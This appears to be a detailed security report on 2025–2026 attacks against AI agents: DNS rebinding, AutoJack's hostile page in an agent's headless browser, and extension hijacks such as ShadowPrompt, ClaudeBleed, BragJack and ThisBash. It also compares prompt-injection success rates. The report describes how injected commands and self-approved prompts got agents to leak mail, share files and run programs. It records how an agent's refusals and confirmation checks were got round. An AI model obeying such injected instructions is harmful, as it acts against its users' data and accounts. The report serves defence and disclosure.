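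The same-origin policy compares names, not numeric addresses. The browser now treats the local service as part of the hostile site, so the page's script may read the service's replies.

The service can detect this from the Host header, where the browser gives the host name it is trying to contact. In a rebound request, that name is the attacker's domain instead of localhost. An origin check alone may miss the attack if the service accepts requests without an Origin header, because browsers omit that header from some same-origin requests. Requiring a token also works, since changing the address doesn't reveal the token to the attacker.

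One confirmed case is CVE-2025-66414, a December 2025 advisory about a TypeScript software kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. The kit included protection against DNS rebinding but left it off by default. If a developer used the kit to run a local web server without a login, a hostile page might have been able to use the server's tools. Version 1.24.0 turned the protection on by default for localhost servers set up in the standard way.

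### Which fix addresses which assumption

Each of these repairs corrects a particular mistake about local connections, and none covers them all.

| Assumption that failed | Where it failed | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| A local connection comes from the user's own software | ClawJacked, both Cline flaws | Check the origin of every browser connection |
| A client describes itself truthfully | ClawJacked | Apply the origin check whatever the client claims to be |
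| Nobody will guess passwords from the same computer | ClawJacked | Limit attempts on localhost too |
| A new local device belongs to the user | ClawJacked | Ask the user to approve it |
| A service on localhost needs no login | Both Cline flaws | Require a secret token |
| A gateway address in a link is safe to use | CVE-2026-25253 | Ask the user to confirm the address |
| A host name always leads to the same computer | DNS rebinding, as in CVE-2025-66414 | Check the Host header and require a login |

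### Browser permission prompts in December 2026

Browser makers have started to restrict these connections. Under a feature called Local Network Access, the browser asks the user before a public website may contact the user's computer or other devices on the local network, such as a router. The feature did not protect most people when Oasis published ClawJacked, because Chrome's prompt did not yet cover WebSockets and Firefox had turned on its restrictions for only some users.

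| Browser | Ordinary requests to localhost | WebSockets to localhost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Prompt since version 142 (October 2025) | Prompt since version 147 (April 2026) |
| Firefox on desktop | Prompt by default since version 153 | Prompt since version 154 |
| Safari | No prompt as of July 2026 | No prompt as of July 2026, but blocks unencrypted connections from encrypted pages |

The Chrome dates come from Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) and Visualware's *Chrome 147+ Local Network Access & WebSockets* (2026), which also says that other Chromium-based browsers made the same change. Layani's report, published in May, lists Chrome among the browsers in which the Cline attack worked, with no automatic protection. By then, that was probably no longer true of up-to-date copies of Chrome.

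Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes how Mozilla introduced its restrictions gradually in 2026. Mozilla then turned them on for everyone in Firefox 153. When Firefox 154 came out, CyberInsider reported that it extended the restrictions to WebSockets. Luz had written in February that Firefox's checks already covered WebSockets, but smayya's development record, *Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*, shows that Firefox skipped those connections by default until version 154.

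Safari is further behind. In July, Gower (2026) was still adding the basic check to WebKit, Safari's engine, in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*, and noted that no prompt existed yet. Safari's mixed-content rule stops encrypted pages from making the kind of connection used in the Oasis attacks, but it doesn't apply to unencrypted pages.

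In current versions of Chrome and Firefox, a public page can no longer open a WebSocket to localhost without the user's permission. In principle, the permission prompt should also catch DNS rebinding, because Google defines a local request by the IP address it goes to. Most people will rarely see the prompt, since local WebSocket connections occur in roughly 0.1% of page loads, according to Chromium's figures. That rarity may make users less likely to approve it out of habit.

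If the user clicks "allow", the server's own checks are the only defence left. Chrome has had a separate permission for localhost since version 145, but it covers every service on the computer. A user who lets a site talk to the site's own desktop program also lets it try to contact any agent on the computer. Anyone who later breaks into the site gets the same access.

Some routes do not trigger a permission prompt. Chromium's developers did not extend the WebSocket restriction to Android WebView, which many apps use to display web pages. Company administrators can also exempt chosen sites or switch the restrictions off. Restrictions have also missed other types of connection. Chrome 154 closed a gap in a feature for background downloads. In June 2025, Google listed WebRTC, which browsers use for live calls, as not yet covered, and the notes for Chrome 147 list only WebSockets and WebTransport,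 a newer alternative. In Firefox, Mozilla left the WebTransport tests off when it turned on the WebSocket restriction.

Chrome's prompt also covers only connections from a public site to the local network or the user's computer, or from a local site to the computer. In CVE-2026-25253, a local dashboard sent the token to a public server, so Chrome would not have shown the prompt. The prompt relies on a person at the browser to answer it, and there was none in AutoJack, an attack that used an agent's own headless browser.

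## Why did a localhost check fail against an agent's own headless browser?

In AutoJack, a web page that an AI agent opened in its own headless browser started a program on the developer's computer. Microsoft disclosed the attack on June 18, 2026, and credited Shaked Ilan of its Defender security research team. The page connected to a local service over a WebSocket, as in the OpenClaw and Cline attacks. Those attacks went through a person's normal browser, but in AutoJack the developer never had to visit the page.

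The local service belonged to AutoGen Studio, a tool for building and trying out AI agents. It is the user interface for AutoGen, an open-source framework from Microsoft Research, so Microsoft was reporting a flaw in its own software. In the README for *AutoGen Studio*, Microsoft describes the tool as a research prototype, warns against using it in production, and leaves features such as login to developers who build real applications.

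### The agent, the page and the local service

The agent in Microsoft's test summarised web pages. When someone gave it an address, it opened the page in a headless browser on the developer's machine.

The hostile page contained a script that contacted AutoGen Studio's MCP service, a WebSocket server on localhost. AutoGen Studio uses this service to start MCP tools, which can run as separate programs on the same computer, and to exchange messages with them. The script specified which program to start, and AutoGen Studio started it with the permissions of the developer's account.

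The model only opened the page. The attack didn't require it to run a program, so training it to refuse harmful commands would not have helped. The browser sandbox didn't help either, because the browser didn't start the program. Microsoft calls the agent a confused deputy, but the term fits AutoGen Studio at least as well, because it used its own permissions to start a program for an outsider.

An attacker still has to get the agent to the page. Microsoft suggests that a user might submit the address, or that a comment on a legitimate news site might send the agent there. The comment would be a prompt injection, which Prompt Shields, a filter Microsoft sells, may detect. If the user submits the address, there may be no injection to detect. Microsoft acknowledges that the filter does not intercept the script that runs once the page is open.

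### Three weaknesses

According to Microsoft, the MCP service accepted a connection only if its Origin header named localhost or its numeric form, 127.0.0.1. The developers had assumed that a hostile page would always have a non-local origin. Microsoft says that a page in the agent's browser passed the check, but this claim needs closer examination. Refusing the connection would have stopped the attack, even with the other two weaknesses still in place.

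AutoGen Studio can require users to log in through GitHub, Microsoft or Google's Firebase. A shared component checked logins but skipped MCP connections, because the developers expected the code handling those connections to do its own check. That code had no check, so turning on login protected AutoGen Studio's ordinary web requests but left its MCP service open. A working check would have stopped the page, which had no login or token to present, unless the agent's browser was logged in to AutoGen Studio.

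The service started whatever program the connection request named, with whatever options the request gave, because it had no list of permitted programs. It would start the Windows calculator or a command shell as well as a real MCP tool. If the service had allowed only approved tools, the page could still have connected, but it could not have run a program of the attacker's choice. That would have stopped the attack Microsoft reported, though an attacker might still have found a way to misuse an approved tool.

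Microsoft considers each of these a reasonable shortcut in a research prototype. That is fair for the origin check, which is a standard defence, but harder to accept for the login setting, because a developer who turned it on had good reason to think it applied to the part of the application that could start programs.

### Did the page really pass the origin check?

Microsoft's account of this step does not match how browsers normally fill in the Origin header. Even in a headless browser, requests from a page on an attacker's site should carry that site's origin, and the page's script cannot change the header.

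It also seems unlikely that the header was missing, because browsers always include it when a page opens a WebSocket to a different origin, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-59950*. The check Microsoft describes should have refused the connection.

Microsoft correctly writes that the origin of a script in the agent's browser is "whatever the agent navigated to". It then says that the script's connection has an origin that passes the check. Both statements can be true if the agent has opened a page on localhost, but Microsoft gives the hostile page an outside address. Elsewhere it says that the origin is acceptable because the browser is on the same machine, which confuses the page's origin with the computer's location.

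Microsoft's account doesn't make clear where the hostile page came from, because it gives a placeholder for the page's address and calls the demonstration a "controlled local proof of concept" on a single workstation. It also classifies the weakness under a standard category for missing origin checks, although it describes a check that existed.

The answer affects who was at risk. If the page had a localhost origin only because of the test setup, the demonstration does not show that a page on the internet could have done the same. If the service did not enforce its check, a page in the developer's normal browser might also have reached it without the agent.

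The Hacker News (2026) inspected two builds of the affected software and confirmed the missing authentication and the unrestricted command. To explain how the page passed the origin check, it repeated Microsoft's statement that anything the agent loads inherits a localhost identity. Microsoft had not changed its wording by August, and there appears to be no public code-level analysis of this part of the attack. The claim that an outside page passed a working origin check therefore remains unexplained.

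Microsoft's more general warning about origin checks is sound for agents that can run code. Such an agent may connect to a local service through an ordinary program instead of a browser, and the program can set the origin to any value. But an attacker would then have to get the agent to run code, which is much harder than getting it to open a page.

Microsoft doesn't say in its post how browser permission prompts would have affected the attack or which version of the headless browser it used. Chrome began showing permission prompts for WebSocket connections to localhost in April 2026, a month after AutoGen Studio's maintainers fixed the flaw, so the research probably predates that restriction.

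### The demonstration and the repairs

Microsoft wrote both the hostile page and the summarising agent for its demonstration. A user started AutoGen Studio, opened the summariser and submitted the page's address. Within seconds, AutoGen Studio opened the Windows calculator on the desktop, which security researchers often use as a harmless way to show that they can start a program. An attacker with the same access could have run other programs with AutoGen Studio's permissions.

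In the demonstration, the user gave the agent the page's address, which is realistic because people do this whenever they ask for a summary of a link. The demonstration did not test whether a comment on another site could send the agent to the page. The Hacker News noted that Microsoft reported no use of the attack outside its research.

The maintainers fixed the code on March 11, 2026, according to a copy of the project's change log published by Morph. Microsoft disclosed the attack three months later. MCP connections now go through the normal login check, and the service no longer accepts a command in the connection request. Instead, AutoGen Studio stores the program's details in advance under a one-time identifier and refuses any connection with an identifier it doesn't recognise.

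These changes address the missing authentication and prevent a page from supplying a command in the connection request. Microsoft lists no change to the origin check and no new limit on which programs AutoGen Studio may start, although it recommends such a limit to people who build their own agent software. AutoGen Studio can run with login turned off, and the login check then adds no protection.

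### Who had the affected code?

Microsoft says that the affected code "never shipped in a published package" and that only developers who built AutoGen Studio from source on GitHub were exposed. It checked version 0.4.2.2, the current stable release on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers install Python software. That version has no MCP service.

But The Hacker News found the vulnerable code in two pre-release builds on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. pepy.tech's *autogenstudio*, an independent record of PyPI downloads, also lists 0.4.3.dev2, dated July 23, 2025, so that build was available for more than seven months before the repair. Microsoft's statement is correct for the stable release but not for PyPI as a whole.

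Microsoft's post is inconsistent on this point. It quotes login code containing the MCP service's address and attributes that code to "the version on PyPI", but later reports that a search of version 0.4.2.2 did not find the address. The quoted code must have come from another build, possibly one of the pre-releases.

Exposure was still small. The standard installer skips pre-releases unless the user asks for one, so most people who installed AutoGen Studio never received the vulnerable code. In the latest quarter counted by pepy.tech as of mid-2026, version 0.4.2.2 had about 30,600 downloads. Neither pre-release was among the eight most downloaded versions, and the eighth had about 1,700 downloads, so each pre-release had at most about that many. These counts include automated downloads and leave out earlier months. To be at risk, a person also had to run AutoGen Studio while a browsing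 agent on the same machine opened untrusted pages.

When The Hacker News published its report in June, PyPI had no safe update for people who had installed a pre-release. The maintainers had not withdrawn either build, and the fixed code was available only from GitHub. A pre-release user who read Microsoft's assurance about PyPI could easily have concluded that they didn't need to do anything.

### Separating the agent from local services

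Microsoft expects the same pattern in other agent software, wherever a powerful local service relies on its local address for protection and an agent on the same machine opens arbitrary pages. Other software besides AutoGen Studio has poorly protected local services. SecureLayer7 describes a WebSocket server in MCP's Python software kit that did not check where connections came from. Version 1.28.1 fixed this, but developers have to turn the protection on. OSV's *CVE-2026-55837* (2026) records a local login helper for the data tool dbt that gave out the user's access tokens without authentication. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* reports that several AI products let outsiders supply the commands that start MCP tools. These cases don't show how often people run a browsing agent beside such a service.

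Microsoft mainly advises requiring authentication on every sensitive local service and separating the agent's browsing from the developer's own identity. The separation can use a different user account, a container (an isolated environment for running a program on a shared operating system) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). These measures give quite different protection.

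| Measure | What it would contain | What it would not contain |
|---|---|---|
| Require a login or secret token for the local service | Connections from pages and programs without the secret | An agent or program that can read the secret |
| Let the service start only approved programs | A page's attempt to run a program of its choice | Misuse of an approved program |
| Run the local service under an account with few permissions | Damage to the developer's files by a program the service starts | The connection itself, and anything that account can reach |
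| Run the browsing agent under a different user account | Theft of the developer's files by a hijacked agent | A page's connection to localhost |
| Run the agent and the service in separate containers | A page's connection to the service through localhost | Flaws in the shared operating system, or network access the developer has opened between them |
| Run the agent on a separate virtual or physical machine | The same connection, with a stronger barrier between the two systems | Attacks on services the agent can reach over the network |

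Even if the agent had run under a different user account, the page in its browser could still have contacted AutoGen Studio, because user accounts keep files apart but normally share the same localhost. AutoGen Studio would then have started the program under the developer's account. Giving AutoGen Studio itself a restricted account would have limited what that program could do, but the attack would still have worked.

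Containers normally have their own localhost, so a page open in the agent's container cannot use localhost to reach a service outside it. The Hacker News specifies separate containers for this reason. If a developer puts the agent and AutoGen Studio in the same container, they share a localhost. The container would still protect the developer's files outside it, but a hostile page could run programs inside it and take any source code or passwords stored there.

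Microsoft recommends a firewall that blocks connections to AutoGen Studio from other machines, which helps against attackers on the same network. That firewall alone would not have stopped AutoJack, because the connection in AutoJack started on the developer's own machine.

Authentication is the most direct of these fixes because the service rejects requests that lack the secret, whatever their Origin header contains. It depends on keeping the secret away from the agent. If the agent runs under the developer's account and can open files, it may be able to read a token stored in that account, and a prompt injection could make it use the token or pass it on. Authentication and separation therefore work better together.

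Isolating the agent protects the developer's computer more than the user's online accounts. An agent in a virtual machine may have no access to local files or services but still be logged in to the user's email. A hostile page that misleads the model can misuse that login as easily as if the agent were running on the user's laptop.

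## What goes wrong between the agent, its extension and the sites it trusts?

A browser agent usually consists of several programs. The user may see only a side panel, while an extension reads pages and clicks in the browser, the language model runs on the maker's servers, and a desktop program opens files or starts other software. The maker's website often connects these parts. In 2025 and 2026, security companies found several products in which one part accepted commands from a sender it should have refused, then carried them out as if the user had given them.

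Any web page the user visited could exploit one of these flaws, but the others required a malicious browser extension on the victim's computer, which made them harder to exploit.

### How the parts pass commands to one another

The security company Forever Security compares these products to a body and a brain, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026). The body is the part inside the browser, which can see the screen and, in some products, open files or use the camera. The brain runs on the product maker's servers and sends the body commands through a page on the maker's own website. The body accepts commands only from that page, which is on perplexity.ai for Comet and gemini.google.com for Chrome.

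An extension can receive commands in a similar way. Its developers list the websites whose pages may send it messages. Anthropic put claude.ai on the list for its Chrome extension, and one kind of message let the website start practice tasks for new users.

Browsers give these parts different amounts of power. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that an extension may change web pages but should not be able to command another extension or the browser itself. However, if a more powerful component accepts commands from a trusted page that the extension may change, the extension can control that component through the page.

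The component that receives a command therefore has to verify who sent it and whether the user wanted it. An origin check shows which site's page sent the message, but not whether the site's own code or another script in the page wrote it. A login doesn't show that the user wanted the command, as cross-site request forgery demonstrates, but several agent products relied on a login for this.

### ShadowPrompt: a flaw any web page could use

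In December 2025, Koi Security, which sells tools for monitoring extensions, discovered that any website could give commands to Anthropic's Chrome extension. The victim only had to have the extension installed and open a hostile page. Koi Security's *ShadowPrompt* reports that the extension has more than three million users.

The extension accepted prompts from claude.ai and all its subdomains. One subdomain hosted software from another company, Arkose Labs, for CAPTCHAs (tests that tell people from bots). An old version of that software was still online and had a cross-site scripting flaw. A hostile page could load that version invisibly and use the flaw to run a script that sent a prompt to the extension. Because the script ran on a trusted subdomain, the extension treated the prompt as the user's request.

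In Koi's demonstration, a malicious site obtained lasting access to the user's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts, with no click or permission prompt. Koi says an attacker could also have sent emails as the user or exported the user's chat history.

The attack needed both the broad list of trusted sites and the flaw in the CAPTCHA software. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concludes that a product's trust boundary includes every origin its code trusts, even if another company wrote the software running there. The agent also made an ordinary web flaw more dangerous. Varonis' *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers* notes that cross-site scripting, which might once have let an attacker steal a cookie, can now give the attacker control of an agent.

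Anthropic confirmed Koi's report within a day and released a fix within three weeks, on January 15, 2026. The updated extension required the exact origin `https://claude.ai`. Koi advised users to check that they had version 1.0.41 or later. Anthropic closed the report on January 27 but reopened it two days later because the CAPTCHA flaw still endangered people with older versions. Arkose fixed that flaw on February 19. The Hacker News (2026) reported the research in March.

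The stricter check blocked attacks through subdomains, but it could not tell Anthropic's own code on claude.ai from a script that another extension had added to the same page.

### ClaudeBleed: other extensions on claude.ai

LayerX reported that problem to Anthropic on April 27, 2026, and it became known as ClaudeBleed. LayerX's test extension added a script that ran as part of the claude.ai page, so the script's messages carried the trusted origin and Anthropic's extension accepted them.

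LayerX stresses that its extension had no special permissions. But it did have to declare a script for claude.ai, so an extension without access to that site could not have used the flaw.

The test extension got Claude to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, take source code from a private GitHub repository, and send an email. It also got Claude to summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outsider and delete the sent message. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the extension could give that confirmation itself because Claude did not tie each approval firmly to a particular action. Claude consistently refused some requests, such as sharing a company's files outside the company. LayerX says it got past such refusals by changing the wording on the page so that Claude misjudged what a button did.

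Anthropic told LayerX that it already knew of the flaw and would remove the code that accepted these messages. According to LayerX, version 1.0.70, released on May 6, kept that code but added an approval box in Claude's side panel. The box was an improvement because other extensions' page scripts can't press buttons in that panel. But it didn't appear if the user had chosen the "Act without asking" mode. LayerX also found a way to start a second panel that behaved as if the user had chosen that mode.

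Anthropic also stopped claude.ai from sending Claude arbitrary text. Messages from the site could now start only the nine tasks that Anthropic had written in advance.

### Manifold: clicks that no person made

In July, the security company Manifold Security showed that other extensions could still start those nine tasks. Three were practice exercises, and three worked with DoorDash, Salesforce and the property site Zillow. The remaining three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

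Anthropic's extension started a task when it detected a click on a particular element of the claude.ai page. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check this, so a script from another extension could simulate the click. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, Anthropic's patch had limited the requests a sender could make without restricting who could send them.

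The danger depended on the user's settings. By default, Claude showed an approval box and read nothing until the user clicked it. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale in this mode. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran without a prompt, and Manifold rated the flaw 9.6. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI agent security* that any extension a user installs can "quietly hijack" Claude, but this overlooks the approval box and the extension's need for access to claude.ai.

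Manifold's published test proves less than those ratings might suggest. The researchers simulated the click from the browser's developer tools and confirmed that Anthropic's extension accepted it. The test shows that an intruder could make Claude start reading the user's mail, but not that the intruder could then collect it. LayerX had found that a script on claude.ai could not see inside Claude's side panel. Malwarebytes lists sending emails among the possible consequences, but the three Google tasks only read data, as The Hacker News (2026) describes them.

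Manifold found a second weakness in how the side panel chose its permission mode. The panel took the mode from its own web address, so a certain address could start it in a mode that skipped approval requests. The panel displayed a warning only after the session had begun. Manifold says only Anthropic's extension could create such an address, so an attacker would need another flaw to use it. LayerX had reported in May that a rival extension could start a panel in this mode. Anthropic may have fixed that flaw before Manifold's tests, which began with version 1.0.72.

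Manifold reported both problems on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day, then closed both reports. It said the ClaudeBleed report already covered the simulated clicks and "remains open pending a complete fix." It classified the second report as informative, because the extension used that mode only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. Anthropic marked its internal report on the underlying problem as resolved before June 9, but The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80 in July and found that it still had both weaknesses.

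The extension left beta in late August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). There appears to be no public confirmation that Anthropic has added the missing check on clicks. A user can reduce the risk by turning off "Act without asking" and removing extensions that don't need access to claude.ai.

### Chrome's Gemini panel

The flaw in Chrome, CVE-2026-0628, gave an extension powers that no website has. Google's Gemini assistant is a web app that people can open in an ordinary tab. Chrome also loads the app in a side panel, where the app can read local files, take screenshots, and use the camera and microphone.

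Chrome lets extensions with a common permission change web traffic, and ad blockers use this permission to stop unwanted requests. An extension could also use it to add a script to the Gemini app. When the app is open in a tab, this is expected behaviour and gives the extension no unusual powers. But Chrome also let extensions add scripts to the app in the panel, where the scripts gained the panel's access to the computer. Google had treated whatever loaded from Gemini's address as its own code, although other software in the browser could alter it on the way.

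Unit 42's test extension turned on the camera and microphone without the user's consent, accessed local files, and took screenshots of other sites. It could also display a fraudulent page inside the Gemini panel, and users would probably trust the page because the panel is part of the browser. The user only had to install the extension and open Gemini.

Unit 42 reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. Google fixed it in Chrome 143.0.7499.192 in early January 2026, two months before the details became public. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10.

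### BragJack: the same idea in five products

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security reported that the same approach had worked on four more products. The name BragJack covers all five cases, including the Chrome flaw that Google had already fixed. The test extension needed two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change web traffic. With these, it put its own code into the page each assistant trusted and sent commands as if it were the vendor.

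What the extension gained depended on what each company had allowed its assistant to do.

| Product | What the extension gained | CVE and repair | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Local files, camera and microphone, screenshots, browser profile | CVE-2026-0628, fixed in January 2026 | $7,000 |
| Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | No CVE | $7,000 |
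| Microsoft Edge | Control of the agent | CVE-2026-55945, fixed on July 2, 2026 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | No CVE | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | No CVE | $600 |

Weizman considered Comet the worst case because Perplexity had given its agent broad powers. The Edge flaw received a severity score of only 4.2, and Microsoft fixed it in version 150.0.4078.48.

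The bounties suggest that all five companies accepted the findings as genuine. For Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, however, the evidence is Forever Security's own account, and users have no CVE record in which to look up a safe version. The Hacker News describes all five attacks as demonstrations, with none seen in real use.

The Hacker News is inconsistent about whether the victim has to click. It says the extension needed a single click to reach the assistants, but it also reproduces a list of capabilities from Forever Security, according to which none of the attacks needed clicks. Unit 42's account may explain the difference for Chrome, since the attack it describes needed no action after the user had opened the Gemini panel.

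### ThisBash: from a website to the whole computer

BragJack gave an extension control of assistants inside the browser. In November, Weizman described how an extension could run programs outside the browser through Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on the user's computer.

The attack, called ThisBash, used Dispatch, a feature Anthropic built so that people could send tasks from their phones to Claude Desktop. Dispatch also accepted tasks from anyone logged in to claude.ai in a browser, although the website showed no link to the feature. An extension that could run scripts on claude.ai could therefore use the login to send tasks in the user's name.

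The victim had to be signed in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop, with Dispatch turned on, the computer awake and the desktop program open. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) adds that the attack could also come through a legitimate extension that had a security flaw or had received a compromised update.

In Weizman's test, the extension sent Claude an instruction to install a software package. Claude paused because the package was unfamiliar, but continued after the extension sent a reassuring reply that appeared to come from the user. The package then opened the Calculator program. With the same access, an attacker might have stolen files or installed a hidden way back into the computer.

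Claude was reasonably cautious, but it sought reassurance from the attacker. Its requests for approval also failed because they appeared on the claude.ai page, which the extension controlled, so the extension could approve them itself. The approval box that Anthropic had added after ClaudeBleed was in a separate panel, where page scripts could not reach it.

The summary of Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* says that an extension could run code even on a different computer. Dispatch connects devices that share a Claude account, so an extension on someone's home computer might reach their work laptop. But Weizman tested the attack with the browser and Claude Desktop on the same computer, and has not demonstrated it between computers. Forever Security says it has seen personal Claude accounts with Dispatch enabled across devices on its customers' work computers, so the possibility is a practical concern.

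Weizman reported the flaw on May 14, 2026. Anthropic accepted it as valid five days later, but closed the report as a duplicate of a problem its own staff had found. According to Weizman, Anthropic said on October 13 that it planned to retire Dispatch by the end of that month. The attack still worked in early November. Anthropic's help page, updated around the end of October, did not mention a retirement. It said Dispatch was closed to new users but that some existing subscribers could "keep using it for now."

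Retiring Dispatch would remove this route. Weizman argues that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack because they also let a website direct an agent on the user's computer. He has not published a test of either.

### Is a malicious extension already dangerous enough?

One objection to this research is that anyone with a malicious extension is already compromised. An extension with access to a site can read the user's private pages there and act through the user's login. LayerX had earlier shown that extensions could read and alter conversations with AI chatbots without using an agent, as Hackread's *Browser Extensions Can Exploit ChatGPT, Gemini in 'Man in the Prompt' Attack* describes. Unit 42 acknowledges that extension attacks often attract little interest because the victim has to install the extension first.

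The reply is strongest for Manifold's finding. Many extensions have permission to read and change every website. If a malicious one has access to Gmail, it can read the mail directly and gains almost nothing by simulating a click on claude.ai. The click would be more useful to an extension that has access only to claude.ai, because Claude can open mail that the user never allowed the extension to see.

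It is much weaker for the Gemini panel and Comet. Permission to change web pages does not normally let an extension read the user's files. In Chrome, the hijacked panel could also switch on the camera without asking.

ThisBash added the most to what a malicious extension could already do. Weizman agrees that such an extension is "already a serious compromise", but argues that permission to use a website should not become permission to run commands on a computer. An extension normally has to exploit a browser flaw to escape the sandbox, but ThisBash did not require one. If the attack also works between computers, an employer could ban risky extensions from its laptops and still be exposed through an employee's browser at home.

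These attacks require the user to install something, but a careful user could still end up with a malicious extension. Unit 42 reports a growing number of malicious extensions in official stores, and says criminals have hijacked or bought legitimate ones, then sent harmful updates to people who already had them. The permissions in the BragJack study would not have looked suspicious either, since ad blockers request similar ones. This evidence does not show how likely an attack on an agent is.

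Anthropic fixed ShadowPrompt, which any web page could exploit, in under three weeks. ClaudeBleed's underlying problem and the Dispatch flaw each remained for months after researchers reported them. This may be because Anthropic considers attacks from other extensions less urgent, although it has not said so publicly. Google and Microsoft treated the equivalent problems in Chrome and Edge as browser flaws and fixed them.

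LayerX recommends that Anthropic authenticate the sender of each message and limit each approval to a single use for one specific action. Authentication is difficult because a rival extension's script may be able to read any secret stored in the page. Single-use approvals are more promising, provided the request appears somewhere the page's scripts cannot reach. For Dispatch, a confirmation on the user's phone would suit people better than one shown by Claude Desktop on the computer about to run the command, because they use Dispatch when they are away from that computer. A browser extension also could not press the button on the phone.

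## How often are agents fooled, and has it happened outside tests?

A hostile page that can't exploit a flaw in the surrounding software has to get the model to follow its instructions. The latest models rarely obey injected instructions in their developers' own tests, and some published attack success rates for browsing are 1% or lower. Outside researchers, using other agents and other attacks, have succeeded in well over half of their attempts. There is much less evidence of harm to real users. Injected instructions appear on live websites, but they cause harm only if an agent reads and obeys them.

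### Training models to resist

Developers try to teach their models to ignore such instructions. In research it calls the "instruction hierarchy", OpenAI trains models to tell trusted instructions, such as the user's, from untrusted ones, such as a sentence on a web page. OpenAI describes robustness to these attacks as a hard, open problem.

This kind of training needs many attacks, and human testers write them slowly. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company automated the search for attacks that worked on Atlas's agent mode, so it could find and patch them before criminals did. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many things and learns from those that earn a reward.

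The SOPBench leak rates and Zenity's attack through a comment on X showed that Atlas remained fairly easy to mislead. An automated attacker finds only the weaknesses it happens to test, and patching them does not show how many are left.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a later automated attacker that learns by playing against a group of models learning to defend themselves. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks, which the defenders then train on. The Hacker News (2026) lists some of the attacks in the sample conversations, including fraudulent payment instructions, theft of cloud credentials and turning off two-factor login. OpenAI used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed a sixth as often on a direct-injection benchmark as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier.

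A direct injection puts hostile text in the chat itself. Browser agents mostly face indirect injection, where the text is in something the agent fetches, and models resist this less well. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct attacks but failed more often when attacks came through tools and external content. The gap remained in October, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). That means about one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with one indirect attack in 35.

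OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and says it also tested the model in realistic browsing environments. But newer models aren't always harder to manipulate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had to adjust both models in November after it saw them become less resistant to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to get around a model's rules, so this isn't direct evidence about hostile pages.

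### Anthropic's browser results

Anthropic has published attack success rates for browsing. When it released a new version of its Chrome extension in 2025, it tested four models without safeguards, with the extension's original safeguards, and with improved ones. The attacker was a program that tried and combined many techniques already known to work. The headline success rate was 1%, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as still a meaningful risk.

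In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 resisted prompt injection much better than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser test scenarios, and presents this as a result for Anthropic's own software. Another company's browser could run the same model with weaker protections.

A perfect score on the 129 scenarios doesn't rule out successful attacks. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, and 2.3% of those attacks worked, the test would still record no successes about one time in 20. The scenarios can't be a random sample, because nobody can sample attacks that haven't been invented yet. Zenity's email attack on Claude in Chrome, reportedly still unpatched in August, is another reason for doubt, but Zenity found it months before Opus 5 came out, so it may not work on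 the newer model.

The perfect score applies only to Opus 5, and Anthropic has released more capable models since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports the company's best result so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection, which measures how often an attacker can get the model to follow an injected instruction. Anthropic tested the public version, in which a safety filter can pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8, so the results describe the two models working together. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card, including its injection tests.

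### Why the published rates do not form a ranking

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the test. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, without added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards.

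Outside researchers often report higher rates than developers do. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) added attacks to 1,091 real web pages, captured with their advertisements and other third-party content. With a conventional agent, 73.1% of the attacks got past the planner, which decides what the agent does next. Iqbal used this agent as a baseline for a new defence, so it may have lacked the filters that commercial products add.

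| Model or agent | Setting | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's Chrome extension, 2025 | Browsing | Program combining known techniques | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
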